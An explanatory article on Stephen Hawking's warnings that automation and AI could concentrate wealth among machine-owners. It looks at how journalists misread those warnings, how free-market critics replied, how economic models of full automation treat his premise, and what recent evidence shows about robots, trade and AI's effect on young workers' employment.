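# Stephen Hawking on automation, AI and economic inequality

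## What Hawking said about machines, jobs and wealth

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a British theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge who worked on black holes and wrote the bestseller *A Brief History of Time*. He was not an economist, and he gave his views on work and wealth in newspaper articles, speeches and one answer on a website rather than in research papers.

From 2014 until his death, Hawking warned that machines could take over much of the work people do for a living, and that a small group of owners could end up with most of the proceeds. Automation here means using machines or software to do tasks that employers used to pay people to do. Economists use the term technological unemployment when people permanently lose work because machines do it faster or more cheaply. Automation can also change who receives a country's income even when everyone keeps a job. Workers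 live mostly on wages, while owners of machines, shares or land receive capital income. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If a firm replaces some of its staff with a machine and its owners keep the saving, the labour share in that firm falls. Redistribution, the subject of Hawking's best-known remark on machines, moves income or wealth from some people to others through taxes, benefits or public ownership.

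### The 2014 essay and the open letter

Hawking's economic warning began as a single sentence in an essay mostly about machines that outstrip human intelligence. *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, appeared in The Independent on 1 May 2014. They wrote that in the medium term AI might transform the economy and bring "both great wealth and great dislocation". The sentence comes between a warning about autonomous weapons in the near term and one about superhuman machines further off. They credited the point to two MIT researchers, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and their book *The Second Machine Age*. They did not say who would get the wealth and who would suffer the dislocation.

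In January 2015 Hawking signed an open letter calling for research into AI's impact on society. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit on whose scientific advisory board he sat, had drafted it. The research agenda behind the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, covered economics in much more detail than he ever did. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) put the economy first among their short-term topics. They warned that automation might push incomes further towards a power law, in which a few people at the top hold a very large part of the total. They asked for studies of the tax structure, minimum wages, the social safety net and basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whatever their work or wealth). They also cautioned that unemployment "is not the same as leisure", because it is closely linked to unhappiness and isolation. Signing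 the letter did not commit Hawking to everything in the agenda, but he had backed a call for research into specific economic policies nine months before he gave the answer that made his economic views famous.

### The Reddit answer of October 2015

That answer came in an AMA ("Ask Me Anything"), a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Hawking could not easily reply live. The moderators of Reddit's science forum therefore took questions on 27 July 2015 and pasted in his answers once he had written them, according to the archived record, *Science AMA Series* (2023). Quartz reported in *Robots Aren't Just Taking Our Jobs* that nine answers went up on Thursday 8 October.

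*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the exchange on jobs in full. A user asked whether Hawking had thought about technological unemployment, in which automated processes "ultimately cause large unemployment by performing jobs faster and/or cheaper than people". The user mentioned the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. The user also asked whether Hawking foresaw a world where people work less because machines do so much, and whether people would always find work or invent more of it.

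Hawking replied that if machines produce everything people need, the outcome "will depend on how things are distributed". Everyone can have "a life of luxurious leisure" if people share the wealth the machines produce, he wrote, but most people may become "miserably poor" if "the machine-owners successfully lobby against wealth redistribution". He added that the trend so far "seems to be toward" the second outcome, with technology driving "ever-increasing inequality".

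Hawking's reply does not answer either question, as Mic's *Stephen Hawking Says Capitalism Is Way Scarier Than the Robot Takeover* pointed out at the time. The user wanted to know whether the work would run out, but Hawking supposed that machines were already producing everything and asked what would follow. Hardly anyone could then earn a living by working, so nearly all income would be capital income. Someone who owned no machines would have no claim on what the machines made, unless the owners gave it away or the state redistributed it. Hawking used "machine-owners" for the people who own the automated means of production and receive its profits. The technology is the same in both of his outcomes, but in the bad one the machine-owners make other people poor by winning a political fight.

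Hawking's first sentence is about an imaginary economy in which machines do everything, but his third is about 2015, when most households still lived on wages. Rising inequality among people with jobs is not yet evidence of what would happen if there were no jobs. Connecting the two requires assuming that the people who were gaining in 2015 would still own the machines later and would use their gains to block redistribution. That may be right, but Hawking did not argue for it.

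### Three misreadings

Journalists reported the answer widely and often wrongly. The most common mistake was to present it as an attack on capitalism. Mic used the word in its headline, as did HuffPost in *Stephen Hawking Says We Should Really Be Scared Of Capitalism, Not Robots*. When Hawking died in March 2018, Boing Boing published *Stephen Hawking's final words to the internet* (2018), with a subtitle that blamed capitalism instead of robots. The word "capitalism" does not appear in his three sentences. The headlines have some basis, since he did worry about private owners who use their money to keep it. But his good outcome requires only that people share the wealth, and he did not choose between ways of doing so. A market economy with private owners and heavy taxes might manage it, and so might public ownership of the machines.

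A Business Insider article published after Hawking's death misdated the answer to 2016, "two years ago". *Stephen Hawking's Warning on Robot Automation is More Relevant than Ever*, from the same week, correctly dates it to October 2015. The error is small but misleading, because a 2016 date makes the answer look like a comment on Brexit or Donald Trump's election. Hawking wrote it more than eight months before the British referendum and over a year before Trump won.

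The most damaging misreading of Hawking's argument treats a conditional statement as a forecast. HuffPost reported that he had "predicted that economic inequality will skyrocket". The headline of the Independent's *Stephen Hawking says robots could make us all rich and free* (2015) added that "we're more likely to end up poor and unemployed". Quartz cut the opening conditional clause, so its version of the reply starts with "The outcome will depend" and reads as a statement about the current economy. Hawking did lean towards pessimism, but he hedged his remark about the trend with "so far" and "seems", and he gave no date or probability. He also did not claim that machines would ever produce everything people need.

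### Wealth and Brexit, July 2016

British voters chose to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016. Hawking had opposed leaving, and in July he wrote an essay for The Guardian about why they had voted for it. Deccan Chronicle's *Brexit will threaten humanity* quoted a passage in which he said that wealth, both how people understand it and how they share it, played "a crucial role" in the decision.

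Saul (2016), in *Stephen Hawking warns human race will perish if pre-Brexit attitudes towards money*, reported that Hawking credited money with making his career possible and said it had "literally kept me alive". He worried that government cuts would take away the support for disabled students that had once helped him. He objected to a narrow idea of wealth and a failure to divide it fairly, which he thought bred envy and isolationism. He believed people would have to learn to share, "just like children".

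He wanted fairer division "both within nations and across national borders". Inequality within countries is the gap among people in one country, while inequality between countries is the gap between their average incomes. The two can move in opposite directions. If a poor country grows fast but incomes rise faster for its rich than for its poor, the gap with richer countries narrows while the gap at home widens. Hawking discussed the two together without distinguishing them, both here and later in the year.

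Saul's account of the essay does not mention automation. Hawking attributed Brexit to an attitude to wealth in July and added machines to his explanation in December.

On 19 October 2016, Hawking spoke at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016), he said that AI "will bring great disruption to our economy" and may offer "new ways for the few to oppress the many".

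### The Guardian article of December 2016

Hawking's longest statement on the subject was "This is the most dangerous time for our planet", published in The Guardian on 1 December 2016, about three weeks after Trump's election. In it he tried to connect factory robots to that election and the Brexit referendum, and both votes to the survival of the species. His argument involves many steps of different kinds.

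Hawking wrote that the automation of factories "has already decimated jobs in traditional manufacturing" and that AI was likely to extend the destruction "deep into the middle classes", leaving only "the most caring, creative or supervisory roles". Price quoted both passages in *This will be the impact of automation and AI on jobs*. Hawking's forecast resembles what economists call hollowing out, a fall in the share of middle-paid jobs while low-paid and high-paid jobs grow. The two overlap because care work usually pays badly and supervision usually pays better, but Hawking was describing jobs that vanish, while hollowing out can happen even as total employment rises.

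Job losses would then speed up "the already widening economic inequality around the world". Hawking also described a second cause of inequality, which does not depend on machines replacing workers. He wrote that the internet and its platforms let "very small groups of individuals" earn "enormous profits" with hardly any employees. A car maker that earned billions also had to pay a great many workers, whereas a successful website can earn as much with a small staff, leaving more for its owners. Hawking called this "inevitable" and "progress", but also "socially destructive".

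"Inevitable" is surprising here, because a year earlier Hawking had written that everything depends on distribution. The two statements are compatible if he meant that technology would inevitably concentrate profits at first, but that political decisions about taxing and sharing them would determine who ends up with the money.

Hawking next turned to the financial crash of 2008, a grievance that did not involve automation. In his account, people had learned that a few individuals in finance could collect huge rewards while everyone else underwrote them. Wadhwa (2016), in *What Stephen Hawking gets right and wrong about 'the most dangerous time'*, included this among the effects of automation. CASTAC's *Stephen Hawking, Automation, and Politics* (2017), a commentary on a blog by anthropologists of technology, tied it to the crash, which is closer to what Hawking wrote. The distinction matters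 for his argument because anger at bankers would explain some of the same votes without automation.

Hawking then discussed how visible inequality has become. Anyone with a phone can now see how the richest live, and he compared access to phones with access to clean water to show that this includes very poor people. Some people who see a better life on a screen move to find it, first to cities and then abroad. In his account, migration puts new demands on the countries where people arrive, reduces tolerance and increases support for populism, which is politics that sets ordinary people against an elite accused of failing them.

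Hawking disliked the results of the Trump and Brexit votes, but he explained them sympathetically. Many people, he wrote, could see not only their standard of living but "their ability to earn a living at all, disappearing", and it was "no wonder" that they looked for a new deal, which "Trump and Brexit might have appeared to represent". He had called Trump a "demagogue" during the campaign, according to *Election of Trump and Brexit vote part of 'most dangerous time' for humanity* in IBTimes UK. But he now wrote that it would be "a terrible mistake" for elites to dismiss the votes as "outpourings of crude populism" or to try to get around them.

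In 2016 AI had not yet spread far into middle-class work, and Hawking presented that as likely to come. It could therefore have caused the votes people had already cast only through fear of the future. Factory automation, the crash, migration and the visible wealth of other people were the parts of his account that were already real, and they could have caused those votes.

The last step in Hawking's argument, which explains the title, is that people must work together to deal with climate change, food production, overpopulation, the loss of other species, epidemic disease and ocean acidification. He warned that humanity had the technology to destroy its planet but could not yet leave it. He thought inequality was dangerous because it turned people against cooperation when they most needed it. Some readers thought this was the main point. The next day, the Centre for the Study of Existential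 Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that Hawking advised, posted a notice titled *Hawking on existential risk, inequality, and humility* (2016). Its long quotation comes entirely from the passage on global dangers and does not mention jobs.

### His remedies and what he left out

Hawking's article gives far less space to proposals than to diagnosis. GeekWire quotes him as saying that world leaders should admit that they "have failed and are failing the many". With resources in ever fewer hands, he wrote, people would have to learn "to share far more than at present". Governments should break down barriers within and between nations, encourage development in poorer countries and retrain workers for a changed economy. CASTAC quotes his condition for retraining, that governments "support them financially while they do so". He also wrote that elites, including himself, needed to learn "a measure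 of humility", "from London to Harvard, from Cambridge to Hollywood".

Hawking did not name a tax or propose a form of ownership that would spread the profits of machines more widely. He also did not mention a basic income, though the agenda behind the 2015 letter had. The word "share" is central to the Reddit answer and both Guardian pieces, but he did not say in any of them who should give what to whom.

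The remedies also fit one version of his argument better than the other, and Hawking never said which version he was planning for. Retraining makes sense if AI leaves some jobs for people, as he expected in December 2016. A clerk might train as a nurse and would need money for a few years. If machines produced everything people need, as in his Reddit answer, there would be no jobs to retrain for, and people would need an income for life.

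In April 2017, Hawking gave a video speech to a technology conference in Beijing, *让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* (2017) ("Let AI benefit humanity and the home it depends on"), in which he mentioned the concern that clever machines could "swiftly destroy millions of jobs". Afterwards the investor Kai-Fu Lee asked him how to restrain the large internet companies, which profit from vast stores of personal data and may shut out smaller rivals. Hawking had called these companies' profits socially destructive five months earlier. He suggested banning the use of personal information and using a form of encryption that the companies could not break, but he didn't address their profits or market power.

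Hawking repeated the line about millions of jobs in his speech to the Web Summit in Lisbon on 6 November 2017. *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (Detrick, 2017) reported the speech the next day. He was a little more guarded in Lisbon than in Cambridge and Beijing, saying that AI "could" bring great disruption to the economy where he had earlier said it "will". *The Rise of Powerful AI Will Be Either the Best or the Worst Thing* (Ingham, 2018) quotes the Lisbon text.

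### A changed line in the last book

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* came out in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death. Its ninth chapter, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, reuses much of what he had published before, including most of the 2014 essay. The chapter replaces the essay's statement that AI might transform the economy to bring "both great wealth and great dislocation" with the statement that it may automate jobs "to bring both great prosperity and equality".

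That turns a warning about disruption into a hope for a more equal society, and it drops the credit to Brynjolfsson and McAfee. The rest of the chapter doesn't explain how automating jobs would make people more equal. The chapter also omits the sentence about economic disruption from an otherwise very similar passage in the Beijing speech. It repeats Hawking's comparison of humans with ants in the path of a hydroelectric project, but not his answer about machine-owners from the same Reddit session. It never mentions that he worried about who gets the money.

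In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors wrote that the short-term impact of AI "depends on who controls it" and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all", a sentence that was unchanged in 2018. His economic argument is about who controls AI, while his warning that AI could end the human race is about whether anyone can. The machine owners in his Reddit answer can choose to keep or share the wealth only while they control the machines.

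## Whether machines that do most work would make most people poor

Hawking gave no numbers in his Reddit answer, so the ones here are hypothetical. In an economy of 100 people who all earn the same wage, ten own 80% of the capital and the other ninety own 20%. The economy produces 100 units of goods a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to capital income. Each of the ninety gets 0.6 units in wages and about 0.09 from capital. Each of the ten gets 0.6 in wages and 3.2 from capital.

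Now suppose machines take over every job. Output triples to 300, wages stop, and the whole 300 goes to owners in proportion to what they own.

| | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.69 | 3.8 |
| Full automation, no tax | 0.67 | 24 |
| Full automation, 30% tax on capital income, paid out equally | 1.37 | 17.7 |

Without a tax, the economy is three times as rich, but ninety people in a hundred are slightly worse off. A tax leaves the ninety with twice their old income and the other ten with more than four times theirs. It costs each of the ten 6.3 and gives each of the ninety a net 0.7. Since each of the ten has nine times as much at stake, they will usually lobby harder, which is a reason to take Hawking's worry about machine owners seriously.

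Still, no group in the table is "miserably poor" on average. An income of 0.67 is about what the ninety had before. But the averages hide the people who own nothing, whose income falls from 0.6 to zero. They need a 20% tax, shared equally, to get back to 0.6, since 20% of 300 is 60, or 0.6 a head.

Real ownership is more concentrated than in the example, at least for shares in companies. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay on full automation, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. They also report that the richest tenth of households hold 93% of publicly traded stock and the poorest half hold 1%. If income in the fully automated economy followed those shares, each person in the poorer half would get 0.06, a tenth of the old wage. Output would have to grow thirtyfold, not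 threefold, before 1% of it replaced what they used to earn. Many of these people own part of a house, but Trammell and Patel expect automation to add little to the value of an ordinary house, because it plays no part in making computers or robots.

So Hawking's conditional holds up as arithmetic. His critics mostly attacked the "if".

### The free-market replies

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helped create the first widely used web browser, replied on Twitter within days. He summarised Hawking as saying that everyone who had ever claimed machines reduce jobs had looked silly, "But I'll be different!" He also suggested that someone buy Hawking an introductory economics textbook, according to CNNMoney's *Stephen Hawking: Technology is making inequality worse* (2015). A year later, Andreessen again argued from history that there were "more net jobs in the world today than ever before".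 Brynjolfsson (2017) included that line on a slide about reasons not to worry.

In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accuses pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any job a machine takes is lost for good. In his account, machines raise productivity and prices fall. People then spend their savings on other things, and new industries hire workers to supply them. He argues that if AI later takes over the new jobs too, the cycle repeats (Shin, 2023). Andreessen concluded that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". In May 2026, a partner at his firm called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" (Fortune, 2026).

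The Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market organisation, answered Hawking more directly in *Stephen Hawking Doesn’t Understand Economics* (2015), which accuses him of accepting technological unemployment too quickly. The article argues that people will want more than machines can supply, however good machines become, and that a machine used for one job cannot be used for another at the same time, so people will always have something to trade. It cites American farming, whose share of workers fell from roughly 45% almost 150 years earlier to under 2% in 2015 without a shortage of food or jobs.

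The farm figures are good evidence that machines in one industry need not cause lasting unemployment, but they are weaker evidence about Hawking's case. People who left the farms found work in factories, shops and offices because no machine of the time could do that work as cheaply. If machines can do the new jobs too, the precedent no longer applies. Andreessen (2014) had heard this objection from an economist friend, who told him that most people are like horses, with "only their manual labor to offer". He replied that he did not believe it and thought people everywhere had far more potential. The farm figures can't show whether he is right about human ability.

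Marc Andreessen had already imagined a world much like Hawking's. In 2014 he asked readers to picture machines that deliver housing, energy, food and health care to everyone for free, with no jobs left in those fields. He called this a "consumer utopia", in a passage that Mother Jones quoted in *What Marc Andreessen Gets Wrong About Our Future Robot Overlords* (2014). Andreessen assumed that everyone would get the goods free, a good outcome that Hawking thought people would have to fight for.

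Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, had read a reprint of the HuffPost article that wrongly presented Hawking's answer as an attack on capitalism. In *Open Letter to Stephen Hawking*, he parodied an economist holding forth on physics, who claims that the universe is 6,000 years old, and told Hawking that he sounded similarly uninformed, like "a brilliant physicist who knows nothing of economics". The letter offers no economic argument. Hawking had no training in economics, but some people with that training agreed with him about the trend.

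The CNNMoney article judged Hawking the winner "according to most experts" and quoted one of them, Erik Brynjolfsson, the MIT economist whom Hawking and his co-authors had credited in their 2014 essay. Brynjolfsson said that "technology is the main driver of the recent increases in inequality". He was not commenting on Hawking, because the quotation comes from Rotman (2014), *Technology and Inequality*, which appeared a year before the Reddit session. His statement supports Hawking's remark about the trend up to 2015, but not his warning about full automation.

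### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

FEE's appeal to trade is the one reply that would still apply if machines outperformed people at every task. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. This is possible because the gains depend on opportunity cost, meaning what each party gives up to make something. FEE's article suggests that people could profitably trade even with aliens who had science-fiction technology.

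Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 units of code or cook 50 meals, and a person can write 1 unit of code or cook 2 meals. The machine's owner gives up 2 units of code for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a unit. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, despite being 25 times slower at it.

If machine time is scarce and code sells for $1 a unit, an hour of machine time is worth $100, and a machine-made meal costs $2. A person who cooks two meals an hour can charge the same price and earn $4 an hour. The machine's owner is glad to leave the cooking to people, as FEE would predict.

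Now suppose that anyone can add another machine for $1 an hour. Competition pushes the price of a meal down to 2 cents and the price of code to 1 cent, so the person can earn at most 4 cents an hour. The person and the machine can each produce as much as before, but an owner who wants both code and meals can now run a second machine instead of choosing between them.

Trade continues in both cases, and meals have become cheaper too, although nobody could live on 4 cents an hour at today's prices. An hour of cooking still buys two meals, so the cook would be no worse off in a world that contained only code and meals. The cook is worse off when paying for things that machines do not make cheaper. Suppose a room still costs $20 a day because the owners of machines want the same land for data centres. The work needed to pay a day's rent would rise from five hours at $4 an hour to 500 hours at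 4 cents.

### Whether cheap goods would make up for lost wages

The other main reply to Hawking is that new technology becomes cheap enough for most people to buy. FEE's *Stephen Hawking’s Final Warning* (2018), published the week after his death, gives the example of the washing machine, which spared women in rich countries hundreds of hours of labour a year. Poor and middle-class families benefited without any redistribution from the manufacturers. Andreessen makes the same point about cars, radios and mobile phones. He wrote that their makers wanted the largest possible market, so they had every reason to cut prices "until everyone on the planet can afford them".

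But families bought those washing machines with their wages, and a person with no income can't buy one at any price above zero. Firms also have less incentive to sell to everyone when most people have little to spend. In the fully automated economy above, the ninety have only 60 of the 300 units of income between them, so a profit-seeking firm would focus more on the ten.

The figures in the table already allow for lower prices, because the tripling of output is a tripling of actual goods. The ninety would do better than 0.67 only if the things they buy became cheaper faster than goods in general. That might happen with food and clothing. Housing is less promising, and Andreessen himself has doubts about it. According to a summary of his 2023 essay, Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), he blames inequality on housing, education and health care. He means this as a case for more technology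 in those fields, but they are large costs for most families, and savings on software would not cover them.

### What economists expect from full automation

Economists have studied Hawking's premise much more seriously in the past few years than they had when he wrote. They mostly agree that full automation could give owners a far larger share of income, but disagree about how large the shift would be and whether it would make workers poorer.

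Trammell and Patel take the side closest to Hawking's. They begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Workers also became more valuable because each had more equipment to use. Both effects held back the concentration of wealth. Robots that need no workers would remove that restraint, because owners could keep adding them without running short of people to operate them.

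Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect a figure above 0.75 for income, because the rich own most of the assets that would gain and can invest in private companies closed to small savers. They also expect inequality between countries to stop narrowing. Poor countries have caught up by giving underused workers modern equipment, and they can't do that when the equipment doesn't need workers.

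But Trammell and Patel forecast inequality rather than poverty. In a note they added in January 2026, they allow that people may keep working and that "absolute wages may even be very high". The gap between machine-owners and everyone else could then widen, as in Hawking's bad outcome, but with everyone getting richer.

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. He thinks this could happen either if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing forever and its income dwarfed the wages people still earned. He focuses on the second possibility. Investors will keep adding machines only while the return compensates them for waiting, which he puts at about 3% to 5% a year, and covers the value the machines lose each year. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete quickly, and he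 finds a loss of 30% a year plausible for advanced AI hardware. The next machine would then have to earn more than 33% a year, however many already existed. If the return ever drops below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with 70% or 80% of income going to capital. In the model in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023), owners likewise receive all national income only in some circumstances.

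Albrecht's distinction makes a large difference in the 100-person economy. If output triples and the labour share stops falling at 30%, wages come to 90 units, or 0.9 each, the same as the 30% tax paid out. The ninety end up with 1.37 each and the ten with 17.7 each, without any redistribution. Wages can fall sharply as a share of income and still rise in amount if output grows fast enough. With output tripled, a worker who owns nothing becomes worse off only if the labour share falls below 20%.

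Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers for as long as they still earn wages, because savers who get less after tax save less, which leaves firms with fewer machines and lowers pay. Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax would slow growth, and by more than it does today. In the fully automated example, the ninety would still be better off with the 30% tax than without it unless output fell from 300 to below about 146. A tax that slowed growth every year could eventually reduce output by more than that.

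The most precise account of wages comes from Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, supposes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute, meaning processing power along with the energy and hardware to run it. In the simplest version of his model, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the compute available, H is the amount of compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. People and computers no longer need each other to produce anything, so their contributions simply add up. An employer will pay a worker no more than it would cost to do the same work by computer. The labour share is H divided by Q + H. When Q equals H, workers get half of all income. When Q is 99 times H, they get 1%, although each of them is paid the same as before.

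Restrepo uses this to explain why comparative advantage would not protect wages in the way FEE supposes. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, it can make both goods and its costs set the prices, as happened in the cook's case when machines became easy to add.

Yet he concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. To prove this, he imagines some of them moving to a zone without AI and working as before. They could earn at least their old wages there, so in a competitive market employers outside the zone would have to pay at least as much. Particular workers can still lose. Someone with a rare skill earns a premium for its rarity, which disappears when a computer can do the last task that required the skill. This pay cut happens suddenly if the software improves suddenly.

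The proof depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce things in the economy. Restrepo acknowledges that it "breaks down" if production also needs another scarce resource, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He thinks the danger is small, since AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They mention rare minerals as a possible limit. They also point out that Restrepo starts from a world with no AI, whereas today's workers would start from partial automation, and his proof doesn't guarantee them today's wages. Finally, they write that workers may not receive what their work is worth if AI companies' shareholders gain overwhelming political power. This objection is closer to Hawking's fear that owners would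 lobby against redistribution, but here the same influence could reduce wages even before anyone proposed redistribution.

### Where the two sides part

The first disagreement is over whether machines can replace all labour. Thompson and colleagues doubt that they can in sport, because spectators want to watch a human struggle. Restrepo replies to such arguments by imagining an AI therapist that is always available and as good as the best in the world, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. Trammell and Patel's argument does not require machines to replace all labour. Some people may always pay to watch human athletes, but most income can still go to capital if machines offer acceptable substitutes for nearly everything else. A few protected occupations would not support a whole population unless people spent much more of their income on them.

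Andreessen's and FEE's arguments also depend on machines staying scarce, though only FEE says so, and the cook's $4 is protected only while they do. Thompson and colleagues give some practical support for expecting that scarcity to last. Chip performance per dollar is improving more slowly than it used to, and they cite an estimate that even if the cost of automating visual tasks halved every year, people would still be cheaper for many of them for decades. The estimate covers computer-vision systems, however, and general-purpose AI may spread its costs over many more tasks.

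The free-market replies hardly discuss who owns the capital. If all 100 people in the example held equal shares of it, full automation would raise everyone's income from 1 to 3, and nobody would need a job or money from taxes. Trammell and Patel see American ownership moving away from equal shares, as private firms held 8% of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. They are more hopeful about politics than Hawking was. Governments now limit taxes partly to encourage people to work, and that reason would disappear once machines did the work. But workers would also lose the power to strike, and Trammell and Patel admit that an elite with a robot army could put down a revolt without any popular support.

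## Whether automation has cut middle-class jobs and widened inequality

Full automation is still hypothetical, but Hawking wrote in *This is the most dangerous time for our planet* (2016) that automation had "already decimated" factory jobs and that inequality was widening around the world. He expected AI to extend the job losses "deep into the middle classes", and ten years later there is some evidence on that too.

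### Robots, Chinese imports and factory jobs

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of manufacturing jobs in the United States fell from about 17.3 million in 2000 to 12.3 million in 2016, a loss of nearly three in ten. It is much harder to determine how many of those five million jobs were lost to automation.

The best-known estimate comes from *Robots and Jobs* by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose model of full automation appears above. They compared local labour markets across the United States, measuring each area's exposure to robots by how fast robots had spread in each industry and how many local people worked in it. Areas with many car plants were highly exposed because carmakers bought the most robots. The 2017 working paper estimated that one more robot per thousand workers cut the share of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points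 and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%. The published version estimated the effects at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%.

If six in ten people have jobs, a thousand workers belong to a population of about 1,670. A job loss equal to 0.2% of that population is roughly three jobs per robot. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of the working paper, puts the loss at 5.6 jobs per robot. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so at three jobs per robot the total loss was around 400,000 jobs.

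Chinese imports eliminated far more jobs than robots did. In "The China Syndrome" (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson also compared local areas, based on whether they made goods that China had begun to export, such as furniture and toys. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. In later work with Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated that this competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and other local businesses. That is five or six times the loss from robots, over a different but overlapping period.

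Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the areas with many robots were mostly different from those that lost work to China, so the two teams were probably not counting the same losses. Both teams compared areas with one another, which leaves the national total uncertain, because one area can lose jobs while people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods. In Germany, which uses more robots per worker than the United States, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that new service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost to robots.

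Hawking's phrase also covers computer-controlled machine tools and software, not only industrial robots. He was right that factory jobs had collapsed and that machines were one cause. He mentioned globalisation in the sentence before but blamed the lost factory jobs only on automation. For the United States, that leaves out a cause that did more damage than robots.

### AI and young workers

The most closely watched evidence on Hawking's forecast is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update of a paper from August 2025. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could do or speed up a job's tasks, and divides them into five groups.

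Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by 10% in the other three. The number in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as it did in the other three groups. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4%, against 6% for the whole sample. Employers have been hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, rather than dismissing them at a higher rate, and base pay has hardly changed. Employment of young people has fallen most in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's AI model Claude do tasks for them, with no similar fall where they mostly use it as an aid.

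Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Rising interest rates could also explain it, since the US central bank began raising them eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates narrows the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But the sensitivity measure relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

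Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes a bigger difference, halving the gap to about 9 points. That result is hard to interpret. AI is good at the written, formal knowledge that people learn at university, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. It may also remove the effect of something else that hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

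The payroll figures also look worse than national ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it could have been zero. The two sources' results are close for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than typical firms. The 19% is therefore good evidence about large white-collar employers, but not about the whole country.

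### Why Danish records show so little

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found only small effects from AI chatbots. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The current version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), compares chatbot users with similar non-users and rules out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2% by December 2024. Of the chatbot users surveyed, 97.7% said the tools had not affected their pay.

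This does not contradict the American result, because an average across all ages would hardly show a problem confined to people in their early twenties. Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at young workers separately and found that early-career jobs had declined in several exposed Danish occupations too. But the decline was no steeper in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in those that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment.

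This is a serious objection to blaming AI, but it depends on what counts as being affected by AI. The American team measures what AI could do in an occupation, while the Danish team measures whether an employer has encouraged people to use it. An employer that stops hiring graduates because it expects AI to do their work next year would count as exposed in the first study and as a non-adopter in the second. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline, along with the wider economy. The Danish records also stop eighteen months before the American ones, and the American gap has grown since.

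### The evidence from late 2026

Studies from the second half of 2026 mostly show that people in exposed occupations are finding it harder to get work, but differ on how much of this is due to AI. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs faster. This matches the payroll evidence on hiring.

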